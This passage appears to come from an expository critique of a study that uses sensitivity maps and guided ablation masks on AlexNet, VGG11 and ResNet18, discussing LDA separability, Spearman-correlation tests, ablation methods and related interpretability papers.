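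Some of the separability must come from the geometry of the augmentations. Rolling an image leaves bars along the borders of the first-order maps, and the elliptical blur leaves a blob in the middle. Convolution preserves position, so a layer of random filters would pass on much of this geometry too.

Geometry may also explain why the maps for erasing stay separable for so long. Unlike colour removal, erasing acts on one region at a time, always centred in the middle three fifths of the image, which gives its maps a shape. Kharyuk and colleagues suggest that erasing distorts an image so severely that a network can hardly compensate for it. But removing colour lowers top-1 accuracy more than erasing does in all three networks, and its maps don't stay separable for as long.

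Mirroring shows even more clearly that separability does not measure an augmentation's effect on the output. Mirroring barely affects accuracy, but its Shapley maps are among the easiest to recognise in the second set.

### Does separability really fall with depth?

The classifier's task changes from one checkpoint to the next, because deeper maps have fewer positions and deeper layers usually have more units. The table gives the numbers for the first set of augmentations. Each split leaves four fifths of the maps for training.

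| Network | Checkpoint | Units | Positions per map | Maps | Training maps per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 64 | 729 | 512 | 0.6 |
| AlexNet | 2 | 192 | 169 | 1,536 | 7.3 |
| AlexNet | 3 | 384 | 169 | 3,072 | 14.5 |
| AlexNet | 4 | 256 | 169 | 2,048 | 9.7 |
| AlexNet | 5 | 256 | 36 | 2,048 | 45.5 |
| VGG11 | 1 | 64 | 12,544 | 512 | 0.03 |
| VGG11 | 2 | 128 | 3,136 | 1,024 | 0.3 |
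| VGG11 | 3 | 256 | 784 | 2,048 | 2.1 |
| VGG11 | 4 | 512 | 196 | 4,096 | 16.7 |
| VGG11 | 5 | 512 | 49 | 4,096 | 66.9 |
| ResNet18 | 1 | 64 | 3,136 | 512 | 0.1 |
| ResNet18 | 2 | 64 | 3,136 | 512 | 0.1 |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 128 | 784 | 1,024 | 1.0 |
| ResNet18 | 4 | 256 | 196 | 2,048 | 8.4 |

Smaller maps give the classifier less information. If two augmentations affect different parts of the image, a 27 by 27 grid records the difference in far more detail than a 6 by 6 grid. Accuracy could therefore fall between AlexNet's first and last convolutional checkpoints even if the deeper units were just as specialised.

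The shortage of maps at the first checkpoint has the opposite effect. AlexNet has about 410 training maps there for 729 features, and LDA has to estimate a covariance matrix with 266,085 distinct entries from them. With fewer maps than features, the matrix has no inverse. There are then directions along which all the training maps of a given variable coincide exactly, so a classifier can separate the training maps perfectly without having learned anything that holds for new units. As *Linear discriminant analysis, explained* (2019) notes, the covariance matrix can be a poor estimate when features greatly outnumber examples. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ with a mixture

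$$\beta\hat\Sigma + (1-\beta)I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Kharyuk and colleagues don't mention shrinkage in their description of the method, and scikit-learn, the software library they used, applies none to LDA by default.

This shortage of training maps should make the variables look less separable at the first checkpoint than they are, yet they separate well there on units the classifier had not seen. High separability in the early layers is therefore a fairly solid finding. The shortage can't explain why separability falls between the first and last checkpoints, since the deeper checkpoints have many more maps per position, but the smaller size of the deeper maps could.

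AlexNet offers a partial check. Its second, third and fourth checkpoints all have 169 positions, so map size can't explain any change in accuracy among them. Kharyuk and colleagues list the fourth as an exception to the downward trend, so AlexNet doesn't show a steady decline over the only stretch where its maps keep the same size. The other exceptions are the third and fourth checkpoints of VGG11 and the fourth of ResNet18. The maps at each of these have only a quarter as many positions as at the checkpoint before, so shrinking maps don't always lower accuracy.

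The exceptions in VGG11 and ResNet18 may come from the classifier. Without shrinkage, LDA tends to do worst on new examples when the number of training examples is close to the number of features. ResNet18 has about 820 training maps for 784 positions at its third checkpoint, so an unregularised LDA would probably do worse there and recover at the fourth, where the exception is reported. VGG11 passes the point where the two numbers are equal between its second and third checkpoints. AlexNet passes it between its first and second, so this doesn't explain the exception at its fourth.

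Even at a fixed map size, a decline could occur without units becoming less specialised. Deeper units respond to larger areas of the image, so a local change such as erasing affects more positions, and the maps of different variables become more alike in shape.

A fair test would reduce all the maps to the same coarse grid, use the same number of units and the same shrinkage at each checkpoint, and include an untrained network for comparison. ResNet18's first two checkpoints already have equal numbers of units and positions, so they are the cleanest pair to compare. The sensitivity values in *Data for "Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks"* are enough for everything except the untrained network. That archive also points to a companion dataset based on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, which could be used to check the trend again.

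### Decodable groups and important groups

Tests of decodability usually use a linear probe, which classifies a network's activations on one image at a time. LDA on sensitivity maps is even further removed from the network's behaviour, because its inputs are variance shares calculated over hundreds of thousands or millions of samples. Recognising a colour-removal map therefore doesn't show that one can tell from the activations whether a particular photograph has lost its colour.

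Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with ablation on the same groups of units. They used four classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For AlexNet, they recorded every unit's activations on 2,500 validation images from 50 classes. For the other three, they used eight classes.

For each target class, such as "bookcase", they described each unit by two numbers. Its selectivity was the difference between its average activation for the target and for other classes. Its magnitude was its average activation over all images. In each layer, they divided the units into four equal-sized strips by selectivity, then divided each strip into four equal-sized cells by magnitude, which gave a 4 by 4 grid.

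They took two measurements for every group. First, they trained a linear probe on the group's activations to predict the class. Then they set every unit in the group to zero and recorded the rank deficit, the number of places the correct class falls in the network's ranking. For the husky in the earlier example, the fall from second place to fifth is a rank deficit of 3. They averaged the rank deficit over the images of the target class.

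The two measurements were highest for different sets of groups. Probes did best on the groups most selective for the target and on those most selective against it, whose units respond more to other classes. Removing the groups selective against the target did not affect the network's ability to identify it. The largest rank deficits came from removing groups that were both highly selective for the target and highly active, and were far greater than those of neighbouring groups in the grid. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only a weak link between selectivity and damage because they ranked units by selectivity alone, which mixes the few important groups with many unimportant ones.

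The size of the effect varied widely between classes. Removing the most selective and most active group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of the bookcase class by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, removing any one group in any layer lowered the rank by no more than 60 places, and the most important group was in the penultimate layer. Very different kinds of damage can also produce the same average rank deficit. The average is 60 if one image falls 600 places and nine don't move, or if ten images fall 60 places each.

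The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, ablating units in the same corner of the grid still caused the most damage, but other groups mattered too. Hayne and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and may spread information about a class over more units. They name MobileNetV2 and VGG16 as the networks that use it, but ResNet101 also uses it and the standard VGG16 does not.

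Their results are good evidence that high probe accuracy doesn't identify the units that matter most for recognising a class. They are weaker evidence that the groups selective against the target are unimportant. For example, a unit might be inactive for juncos and active for most other birds. A probe can use its inactivity as evidence of a junco, but the unit is already close to zero on junco images, so setting it to zero there changes almost nothing. Removing it might make the network mistake other birds for juncos, but a rank deficit averaged only over junco images would not include those errors.

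A related problem is that zeroing a very active group is a bigger intervention than zeroing a quiet one. Hayne and colleagues list other limits. They chose the grid size by hand, groups in different layers contain different numbers of units, and they studied selectivity for classes but not for simpler features such as colour. Sensitivity to augmentations is closer to selectivity for simpler features, so their findings don't transfer directly to sensitivity maps.

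### Newer evidence from other kinds of network

Two studies from 2026 found similar gaps in language models. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, studied models that classify whether a speaker is cognitively impaired, using a recording or transcript of the person describing a picture. They selected the top 0.5 percent of neurons by how much more often they were active for one group of speakers than for the other. Five of the eight models they tried were reliable enough for this search, which produced 24 sets of neurons. They compared the effect of removing each set with that of removing random sets of the same size from the same layers.

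Seven of the 24 sets shifted the model's judgements clearly more than the random sets did. In the most striking case, removing one set from the model Kimi-Audio reversed 88 percent of its correct "healthy" judgements, against 16 percent for random sets. But when Zhao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the diagnosis from the neurons, random neurons did about as well as the selected ones. The classifiers also outperformed the models' own answers. On one collection of recordings, classifiers trained on selected neurons scored between 0.92 and 0.97, and the models scored between 0.67 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Information about the diagnosis was therefore spread widely through the models, which left much of it unused, while a few small sets of neurons largely controlled the answer.

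All 24 sets of units had contrasting activity, but ablation had a clear effect for only seven. Selecting units by their activity gave the researchers candidates, and they needed ablations to find out which ones had a causal effect. Units that stand out in a sensitivity map are also candidates that need to be tested by ablation.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examines cases where decoding and ablation agree. It studies attention heads, which move information between words, in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen, removing five heads cut the probability of the correct answer in clock-time arithmetic to about 15 percent of its former value on average. A classifier could identify the type of task from the activations of such heads, and restoring the leading head's activation while the model processed the question repaired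 82 percent of the damage.

If that head carried the instruction "add", copying its activation from an addition question into a subtraction question should have pushed the model towards adding. The copy made the sum more likely, but copying from a question with the same operation as the target had a slightly larger effect, so the head was transmitting something broader about the question. Quirke ran the full version of this test on roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and found no clean transfer of an operation in any of them.

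His result also limits what LDA and ablation together could show about an image classifier. Suppose LDA recognises a unit's map as colour removal, and ablating the unit harms the network's predictions. The unit matters, but it may matter for a reason other than colour, such as a shape it also detects.

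## How does guided ablation test the estimates, and what did it find?

A unit can stand out in a sensitivity map without affecting the predictions, so Kharyuk and colleagues damaged the activations their maps marked. They turned the maps into masks, grids of numbers that multiply the activations while the network runs, and gave the damaged networks both ordinary and augmented photographs. If the maps for colour removal mark activations that a network uses for colour, damaging those activations should affect its predictions differently for grey photographs than for coloured ones.

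The results fit this expectation for hue in all three networks, and in most cases for Gaussian blur, colour removal and erasing. In ResNet18 the effects were very small. When the masks came from total Sobol indices, the expected pattern mostly disappeared.

### From maps to masks

Let *a* be an activation and *s* its sensitivity to the chosen variable, between 0 and 1. The raw mask replaces *a* with *sa*, and the inverse mask replaces it with (1 − *s*)*a*. The threshold mask changes only the most sensitive activations:

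$$a' = \begin{cases} \alpha a & \text{if } s \ge t_q \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t_q$ is the *q*-th quantile of all the sensitivities at the checkpoint, so *q* = 0.9 marks the top tenth of activations and *q* = 0.5 marks the top half. Kharyuk and colleagues used *q* values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and α values of 0, 0.5 and 1.5.

For example, an activation of 8 with a sensitivity of 0.3 becomes 2.4 under the raw mask and 5.6 under the inverse mask. Under a threshold mask, it becomes 0, 4 or 12, depending on α, if 0.3 passes the threshold, and stays at 8 otherwise. AlexNet's second checkpoint has 32,448 activations, so a threshold mask there changes between about 3,245 and 16,224 of them. The masks are the same for every photograph. Because sensitivity varies with position, a mask can damage the centre of a unit's grid without affecting the edges.

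Three values of α and five of *q* make 15 threshold masks, and the raw and inverse masks bring the total to 17. The published correlations confirm this number. With 17 masks and no ties, Spearman's formula becomes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{816}$$

and the sum in the numerator is always even. The possible values therefore start at 1 and continue 0.998, 0.995, 0.993, 0.990 and so on, in steps of about 0.00245. Nearly all the published correlations are on this list, and 16 or 18 masks would have produced a different one. The few exceptions, such as 0.999, would arise if two masks gave exactly the same accuracy.

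The number 17 also suggests that each mask acted on all the convolutional checkpoints at once, since measuring accuracy separately for each would have produced several times as many values. Kharyuk and colleagues left the fully connected layers undamaged because the last of them determines the prediction.

Only the five masks with α = 0 are strictly ablations. The five with α = 0.5 weaken the marked activations, and the five with α = 1.5 amplify them. Amplification can compound across checkpoints. In AlexNet, which has five convolutional checkpoints, a signal that passed only through marked activations would grow to about 7.6 times its normal strength.

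The raw mask reverses the idea of guided ablation because it weakens the least sensitive activations most. It also weakens activations drastically when it uses Shapley values or first-order indices. These shares add up to at most 1, so the average among eight variables is at most an eighth, and the mask reduces a typical activation to an eighth of its value or less. For the same reason, most inverse masks do little damage.

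### The matching test

The test compares how a set of masks affects clean photographs with how the same masks affect augmented ones. It has four steps:

1. Choose a network, a type of sensitivity estimate and a variable, such as colour removal, and build the 17 masks from that variable's maps.
2. Run the network on unaltered photographs under each mask and record its top-1 accuracy, which gives a list of 17 numbers.
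3. Apply one augmentation to the photographs and repeat the runs with the same masks, which gives a second list.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists.

The correlations are arranged in matrices with a row for each augmentation of the photographs and a column for each variable used to build masks. For each combination of network and estimate type, the first set of augmentations gives a 5 by 8 matrix and the second gives a 7 by 10 matrix. With three networks and three types of estimate, there are 990 correlations in all. In 108 of them, which lie on the diagonals, the masks and the augmentation share a variable.

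If the estimates are right, Kharyuk and colleagues expect the correlations on the diagonal to be lower than the others.

A small example with five masks shows what the correlation picks up. The numbers are top-1 accuracies in percent.

| Mask | Clean photographs | Unrelated augmentation | Matching augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 45 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 33 | 36 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 9 |
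| 5 | 10 | 9 | 24 |

The unrelated augmentation lowers every accuracy but leaves the masks in the same order, so the correlation is 1. The matching augmentation swaps masks 2 and 3, and masks 4 and 5, in the ranking. Four masks each move by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The correlation therefore does not detect a loss of accuracy that preserves the order. If the matching augmentation had given 40, 12, 8, 4 and 1, the network would have kept working under the mildest mask and failed under all the others. The test is meant to detect this kind of joint effect, but the correlation would still be 1.

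A low correlation also doesn't show whether the damage harmed the augmented photographs more or less than the clean ones. In the example, mask 5 harms the augmented photographs far less.

One could also argue the opposite, that the matching correlation should be higher than the others. If the masks remove the activations that react to hue, the rest of the network should react less to hue, so photographs with altered hues should give results closer to those of clean photographs. Expecting a lower correlation makes sense if the network needs the marked activations to handle unusual colours. Variance shares alone don't determine which of these is true.

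### What the augmentations do to undamaged networks

Before any ablation, some augmentations lower the networks' accuracy much more than others. This table gives the loss of top-1 accuracy in percentage points, compared with clean photographs. For augmentations with random parameters, Kharyuk and colleagues tried three settings on each validation image.

| Augmentation | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
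|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 22.39 | 17.24 | 14.33 |
| Colour removal | 22.36 | 13.91 | 13.78 |
| Erasing | 16.62 | 10.14 | 12.60 |
| Gaussian blur | 11.20 | 10.86 | 7.80 |
| Contrast | 10.04 | 9.19 | 8.04 |
| Saturation | 9.31 | 5.65 | 4.30 |
| Rotation | 7.21 | 8.54 | 7.10 |
| Brightness | 6.71 | 6.35 | 5.65 |
| Rolling | 5.95 | 3.69 | 3.73 |
| Elliptical blur | 1.32 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| Sharpening | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
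| Mirroring | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

These losses partly reflect the chosen ranges. The hue shifts cover the whole colour wheel, so a green frog can turn magenta, while rotations stop at 10 degrees. Comparing hue with rotation therefore means comparing an extreme change with a mild one.

ResNet18 loses the smallest proportion of its accuracy under most augmentations. VGG11 loses a smaller proportion under erasing and, only slightly, under sharpening and elliptical blur.

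### Where the matching masks stand out

The next table gives the diagonal correlations for Shapley values and first-order indices. An asterisk means that the matching masks gave a lower correlation than the masks for any other variable did on the same photographs.

| Augmentation | AlexNet, Shapley | AlexNet, first-order | VGG11, Shapley | VGG11, first-order | ResNet18, Shapley | ResNet18, first-order |
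|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.730* | 0.716* | 0.650* | 0.576* | 0.971* | 0.968* |
| Colour removal | 0.919* | 0.949* | 0.875* | 0.843* | 0.993 | 0.988 |
| Erasing | 0.821* | 0.819 | 0.858* | 0.880* | 0.978* | 0.998 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.917* | 0.919* | 0.968 | 0.880* | 0.936* | 0.968* |
| Contrast | 0.904 | 0.853* | 0.917 | 0.873 | 0.961* | 0.949* |
| Saturation | 0.816* | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.875 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
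| Rotation | 0.953* | 0.919* | 0.993 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Brightness | 0.936* | 0.939* | 0.929* | 0.853* | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| Rolling | 0.924* | 0.924* | 0.988 | 0.944* | 0.995 | 0.993* |
| Elliptical blur | 0.990 | 0.953* | 0.995* | 0.961* | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The matching correlations for sharpening and mirroring, which the table omits, are all close to 1.

Kharyuk and colleagues name Gaussian blur, colour removal, erasing and hue as the augmentations whose matching masks stand out most, and see this as support for their estimates. Hue is the clearest case, as its matching mask gives the lowest correlation in the row all six times. The same is true five times for Gaussian blur and four times each for colour removal and erasing. It is also true four times each for brightness and rolling, though their correlations are mostly closer to 1.

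Across all twelve augmentations, the matching masks gave the lowest correlation in a little under half the rows for Shapley values and a little over half for first-order indices. If the estimates were unrelated to the effects of the damage, this would happen in about one row in nine. The rows are not independent, since each column uses a single set of clean accuracies, but the excess is too large to dismiss as luck, so at least some of the maps contain information about how damage and augmentations combine.

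Some of the successes were tiny, however. For brightness in AlexNet, the matching Shapley masks gave 0.936 and the saturation masks gave 0.939, the smallest difference possible with 17 masks. Rolling succeeded in ResNet18 by the same margin, and rotation failed by that margin in VGG11 with first-order indices.

The best evidence comes from pairs of variables that show opposite patterns. In VGG11, with first-order indices, photographs with an erased rectangle gave a correlation of 0.880 under the erasing masks and 0.971 under the colour-removal masks. Grey photographs gave 0.990 under the erasing masks and 0.843 under the colour-removal masks. Each kind of photograph therefore had its lower correlation under the masks for its own variable. This can't be explained just by the erasing masks being more disruptive, which would have given them the lower correlation for both kinds of photograph,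 or by erasing being the harsher augmentation, which would have given erased photographs the lower correlation under both sets of masks.

The result for erasing is less convincing in AlexNet. With first-order indices, the matching masks gave 0.819, but the masks for the order of the augmentations gave 0.772. Order has low first-order indices throughout, so it is unclear why its map would mark activations that matter especially for erased photographs.

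Sharpening fails the test because its own masks never give the lowest correlation for sharpened photographs. In AlexNet, the Gaussian blur masks do (0.924 for Shapley values), as they do in VGG11 and ResNet18 when the estimates are first-order indices. As Kharyuk and colleagues point out, blurring and sharpening act on the same property of an image. The networks' activations vary little with sharpening, so the blur maps may be a better guide to the activations that respond to sharpness.

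### Confusion among the colour changes

The second set contains four changes to colour and light: brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Kharyuk and colleagues found that the effects of these changes overlap, and VGG11's first-order indices illustrate the overlap well.

| Photographs altered by | Brightness masks | Contrast masks | Saturation masks | Hue masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.853 | 0.953 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
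| Contrast | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.887 | 0.865 |
| Saturation | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.875 | 0.752 |
| Hue | 0.939 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.576 |

Changes in contrast give almost the same correlation under all four sets of masks. Changes in saturation deviate most under the hue masks, by a wide margin. Mirrored photographs and photographs with a blurred ellipse keep correlations of 0.99 or more under the hue masks, so these masks are not disruptive in general. The maps therefore separate colour changes from mirroring and blurring much better than they separate one colour change from another.

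That is roughly what one would expect from the correlations between the maps. Units sensitive to hue are often sensitive to saturation too, at least in the early layers, and masks built from overlapping maps damage many of the same activations. The maps for colour removal overlap most strongly with those for saturation and hue, but this overlap remains untested because colour removal belongs to the first set of augmentations, and Kharyuk and colleagues combined masks and photographs only within each set.

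AlexNet shows a similar confusion. With Shapley values, changes in saturation gave 0.816 under their own masks and 0.821 under the hue masks, a difference of only two of the smallest possible steps. With first-order indices, the hue masks gave 0.770, lower than the 0.907 from the saturation masks. In ResNet18, contrast does better than every other colour change except hue, but its masks also give the lowest correlation for photographs with altered brightness.

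### Why total indices fail

With total Sobol indices, the matching masks gave the lowest correlation in only about one row in six, not much more often than chance. These rows include colour removal in AlexNet and VGG11, and brightness, contrast and hue in ResNet18. Kharyuk and colleagues suggest that the rate is low because interactions make the total-index maps of different variables, and therefore the masks, more alike.

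In several rows, the matching masks stand out in the wrong direction, with the highest correlation. When VGG11 processed photographs with altered hues, the hue masks gave a correlation of 0.998, while the masks for the other nine variables gave between 0.939 and 0.983. AlexNet's hue masks and both networks' erasing masks also gave the highest correlations in their rows. Excessive similarity between the masks would explain why the matching ones don't stand out, but it doesn't explain this pattern, because the matching masks should then fall anywhere in the row.

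The reversal fits the opposite prediction, that removing the activations most sensitive to hue makes a network less affected by hue. That may not be the right explanation, since many of the masks do something other than remove activations. But the same test gives low diagonals for one type of estimate and high ones for another, and either result could pass for success if nobody had predicted the direction beforehand. Kharyuk and colleagues did state which direction they expected, so their results for Shapley values and first-order indices count in their favour. The results would be stronger evidence if a theory explained why the damage should act in that direction.

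### ResNet18's high correlations

Every correlation for ResNet18 is above 0.93, and most are above 0.98. Kharyuk and colleagues describe ResNet18 as the network most resistant to distortions under the conditions of their study. But they also say that top-1 accuracy is a "strong averaging" that hides differences, most of all in this network.

A high correlation is weak evidence of resistance, because the masks can keep their order however much accuracy ResNet18 loses. ResNet18's losses without damage don't explain the difference between the networks either. Erasing lowers its accuracy by 12.60 points and VGG11's by only 10.14, but with first-order indices the corresponding correlation is 0.998 for ResNet18 and 0.880 for VGG11.

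ResNet18's skip connections don't let information bypass the damage, so they don't explain this result. They carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output, but the masked checkpoints lie at the ends of the network's stages, after that addition. The mask therefore acts on both the skipped signal and the signal that went through the block.

### Grouping the results by similarity

Kharyuk and colleagues also applied hierarchical clustering to the lists of accuracies. Each item is a combination of a masking variable and an augmentation, such as hue masks on rotated photographs. The distance between two items with a correlation of ρ is

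$$\tau(\rho) = \sqrt{1 - |\rho|}$$

The method starts with each item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measuring the distance between clusters as the average distance between their members. Items that stay alone until the late merges are unlike all the others.

The square root makes small differences more visible. Swapping two neighbouring masks lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.998 and gives a distance of 0.05, while the lowest correlation in the matrices, 0.576, gives a distance of 0.65. The second drop in correlation is 173 times as large as the first, but the distance is only 13 times as large. Because the formula ignores the sign of ρ, it would treat two lists in exactly opposite orders as identical.

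Items that share a masking variable tended to group together, especially in ResNet18. Kharyuk and colleagues suggest that the damage affects the networks more than the augmentations do. A simpler explanation is that the masks for a given variable produce accuracies in much the same order whatever photographs the network receives, as the high correlations in the matrices indicate.

Several matching items from the first set stayed apart for a long time: Gaussian blur and erasing in AlexNet, and erasing, colour removal and rolling in VGG11. In ResNet18, Gaussian blur and erasing did not stay apart for long. In the second set, the colour changes merged early in all three networks, but the details of the grouping differed between networks and types of estimate. With total indices, most items were so close together at the start that the first merges meant little.

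The clustering agrees with the matrices but doesn't independently confirm them, because both come from the same accuracies. A matching item with an unusual order of accuracies will have a low correlation in its matrix and a large distance from its neighbours in the clustering. The clustering also compares damaged networks with different masks, whereas the matrices only compare each list with its clean counterpart.

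### Seventeen masks, but fewer independent tests

The threshold masks are nested, so every activation marked at *q* = 0.9 is also marked at 0.8, and so on down to 0.5. Removing more of the sensitive activations nearly always does more harm, so the five ablation masks will usually rank in the same order of harm for clean and augmented photographs. The five masks that halve activations should behave the same way. Much of the agreement between two lists therefore comes from the nesting, which helps explain why correlations below 0.9 are rare even on the diagonal.

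This also means the correlation would be almost useless for the ablations alone. If removing the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of activations lowers accuracy at each step for every kind of photograph, each correlation is 1, even if accuracy falls much further for grey photographs than for coloured ones. The matching test can detect differences only because it mixes removal with weakening, amplification and rescaling. A low correlation might mean, for example, that amplifying the top half is worse than removing the top tenth for clean photographs but not for augmented ones. Such a change in order is only loosely related to the claim that a unit is needed for colour.

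A more direct measure would compare sizes of effects. Let $A(u, m)$ be the accuracy on photographs with augmentation *u* under mask *m*, with 0 standing for no augmentation or no mask. The difference

$$\big[A(0,0) - A(0,m)\big] - \big[A(u,0) - A(u,m)\big]$$

compares what the mask costs on clean photographs with what it costs on augmented ones. A positive value means that the mask does more harm to the clean photographs. For example, if a colour-removal mask lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 56 to 40 percent on coloured photographs and from 34 to 30 percent on grey ones, the difference would be 12 points. Unlike the correlation, this measure has a sign and can be calculated for a single ablation. It needs care when the augmentation has already ruined accuracy, since there is then less left to lose.

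### Strong and weak augmentations

With first-order indices, the matching correlations on the diagonal also tend to be lower for augmentations that reduce the undamaged network's accuracy more. Across the twelve augmentations, the Spearman correlation between this loss of accuracy and how far the matching correlation falls below 1 is about 0.77 for AlexNet and VGG11 and 0.66 for ResNet18. A harsh augmentation can change the order of the accuracies more, whether or not the masks fit it. Hue's position as the lowest value on the diagonal is therefore weaker evidence about the hue maps than the comparison with other masks on the same photographs.

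Kharyuk and colleagues found that masks from other variables also had a considerable effect for erasing, hue, contrast, Gaussian blur and colour removal. They take this as a sign that the networks are unstable under these changes. In AlexNet, masks built from the Shapley values of the class variable gave a correlation of 0.909 on photographs with altered hues, lower than the 0.924 for rolling under its own masks. A correlation of around 0.92 therefore means little unless it is compared with the results of other masks on the same photographs.

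Mirroring is at the other end of the scale, causing only about 45 more errors in AlexNet over 50,000 photographs. Its correlations are close to 1 for every set of masks in every network. Both before and after damage, a network has almost the same accuracy on mirrored photographs as on clean ones. The two lists would therefore be nearly identical even if the maps were wrong, so the test can't show whether the structured maps for mirroring are right.

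An augmentation can still be testable when it causes only a small loss in the undamaged network. Sharpening lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only 0.43 points, but the Gaussian blur masks gave sharpening a correlation of 0.924, which reflects slightly more reordering than moving one mask seven places. The correlation doesn't show whether the damage made the network much more sensitive to sharpness or several masks had such similar accuracies that a small change reshuffled them.

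### What the missing random masks would add

Kharyuk and colleagues list no random masks, which would show how far the correlations fall when the same number of activations is ablated without guidance. When the estimates are first-order indices, the masks for the order of the augmentations may serve as a rough substitute. A threshold mask always marks the top tenth or the top half of the activations, even if all the sensitivities are close to zero. For a variable with almost no first-order effect, sampling error probably determines much of the ranking, so the marked activations should be fairly arbitrary.

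By this standard, VGG11 does well. The order masks gave correlations of at least 0.994 for all five augmentations in the first set, while the matching masks gave correlations between 0.843 and 0.944 for all but sharpening. In AlexNet, the matching masks did better than the order masks for rolling, colour removal and Gaussian blur, but worse for erasing. The substitute is imperfect because sampling errors may be larger in certain units or layers, which would make the order masks less arbitrary than they seem.

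Even masks that beat random ones might do so because of which positions they ablate. Erasing mostly affects the middle of a photograph and rolling mostly affects its borders, so a mask drawn by hand over the centre or the borders of every unit's grid might pass the test for these two augmentations without any information about individual units. Hue changes and colour removal affect the whole photograph, so the masks' success with them in AlexNet and VGG11 is better evidence that the estimates identify the right units.

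Much of this can be checked without rerunning the networks. The archive *Data for "Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks"* contains the top five predictions and the final-layer outputs from the masking runs. One could use these to recalculate the accuracies on resampled sets of photographs to see which swaps are stable, separate the ablations from the amplifications, and measure the differences in percentage points. Random and hand-drawn masks would need new runs.

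## What else could explain the damage?

If new runs showed that a colour-removal mask lowers AlexNet's accuracy far more than a random mask of the same size, that would support the sensitivity estimates, but the extra damage could have other causes. The replacement values may be unlike any that occurred during training, or the code may alter something other than the intended units. The marked units may happen to be the most active ones, or the network may lose more capacity than it can spare.

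### Unnatural activations

Setting a unit to zero removes the information it carries about the image, but it also removes the unit's usual level, which later layers were trained with. Suppose a unit gives 10 for coloured photographs and 12 for grey ones, in equal numbers, and the next layer subtracts 11, which normally leaves −1 or +1. Zeroing the unit leaves −11 for every photograph.

The common alternatives are to replace the activation with its mean over many images, or with the unit's value for another image chosen at random, which is called resampling. In 2024, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that gives the network the lowest loss.

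| Replacement | Next layer works with | Mean squared change | What the network loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −11 | 122 | The information and the usual level |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | The information |
| Resampled value | −1 or +1 at random | 2 | The link between value and image |
| Optimal constant (for squared error) | 0 | 1 | The information, at the lowest possible cost |

Zeroing causes damage of 122, of which 121 comes from the lost level and only 1 from the lost information. Resampling causes twice as much damage as substituting the mean because, half the time, it gives the network a grey photograph's value for a coloured photograph, or the reverse.

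Mean ablation can do more damage than zeroing. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the tenth, and the next layer treats anything above 0.5 as a detection. The mean is 1, so mean ablation causes a false detection in nine images out of ten, while zero, the optimal constant here, causes one missed detection in ten.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with mostly zero weights and studied the few parts that one of them uses to close a string of text with the right quotation mark. Fixing one of these parts at a constant value raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per word piece (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Zeroing the same part raised the loss by 0.000147 nats, nearly six times as much. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from losing that constant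 value.

Gao and colleagues used mean ablation to delete everything outside the parts they had identified, and checked that the model could still do its task. They found resampling a much harder test to pass. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance far more often than they help, and so are unlikely to make an explanation look better than it is. That argument works for their test because damage counts against the explanation, but in guided ablation damage counts in favour of the sensitivity estimates, so unnatural activations would make the estimates look better.

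Kharyuk and colleagues set activations to zero in all their strict ablations. This may be harmless for a single unit, since many units in image classifiers turn negative numbers into zero and so are often at zero anyway. But it is far from normal for half of a checkpoint's activations to be zero in the same places for every photograph.

### The wrong target

An ablation can also miss its intended unit. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for removing attention heads from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Each layer concatenates the outputs of its heads, then mixes them by multiplying by a matrix. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, so the slice could contain contributions from all 12 heads.

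If two heads output 3 and 5, and a matrix computes their sum and difference, the layer outputs 8 and −2. Removing the first head should give 5 and −5. Zeroing the first slice of the layer's output instead gives 0 and −2, which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Huang compared the faulty method with a corrected one on a copying task. The model reads four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the damage under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

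The same kind of mistake is possible in an image classifier. In ResNet18, zeroing a unit before the skip connection rejoins the main path differs from zeroing it afterwards. Huang's code checks for such errors before each experiment. For guided masking, a mask of all ones should leave every score unchanged, and a mask for one unit should change only that unit's activations at the checkpoint.

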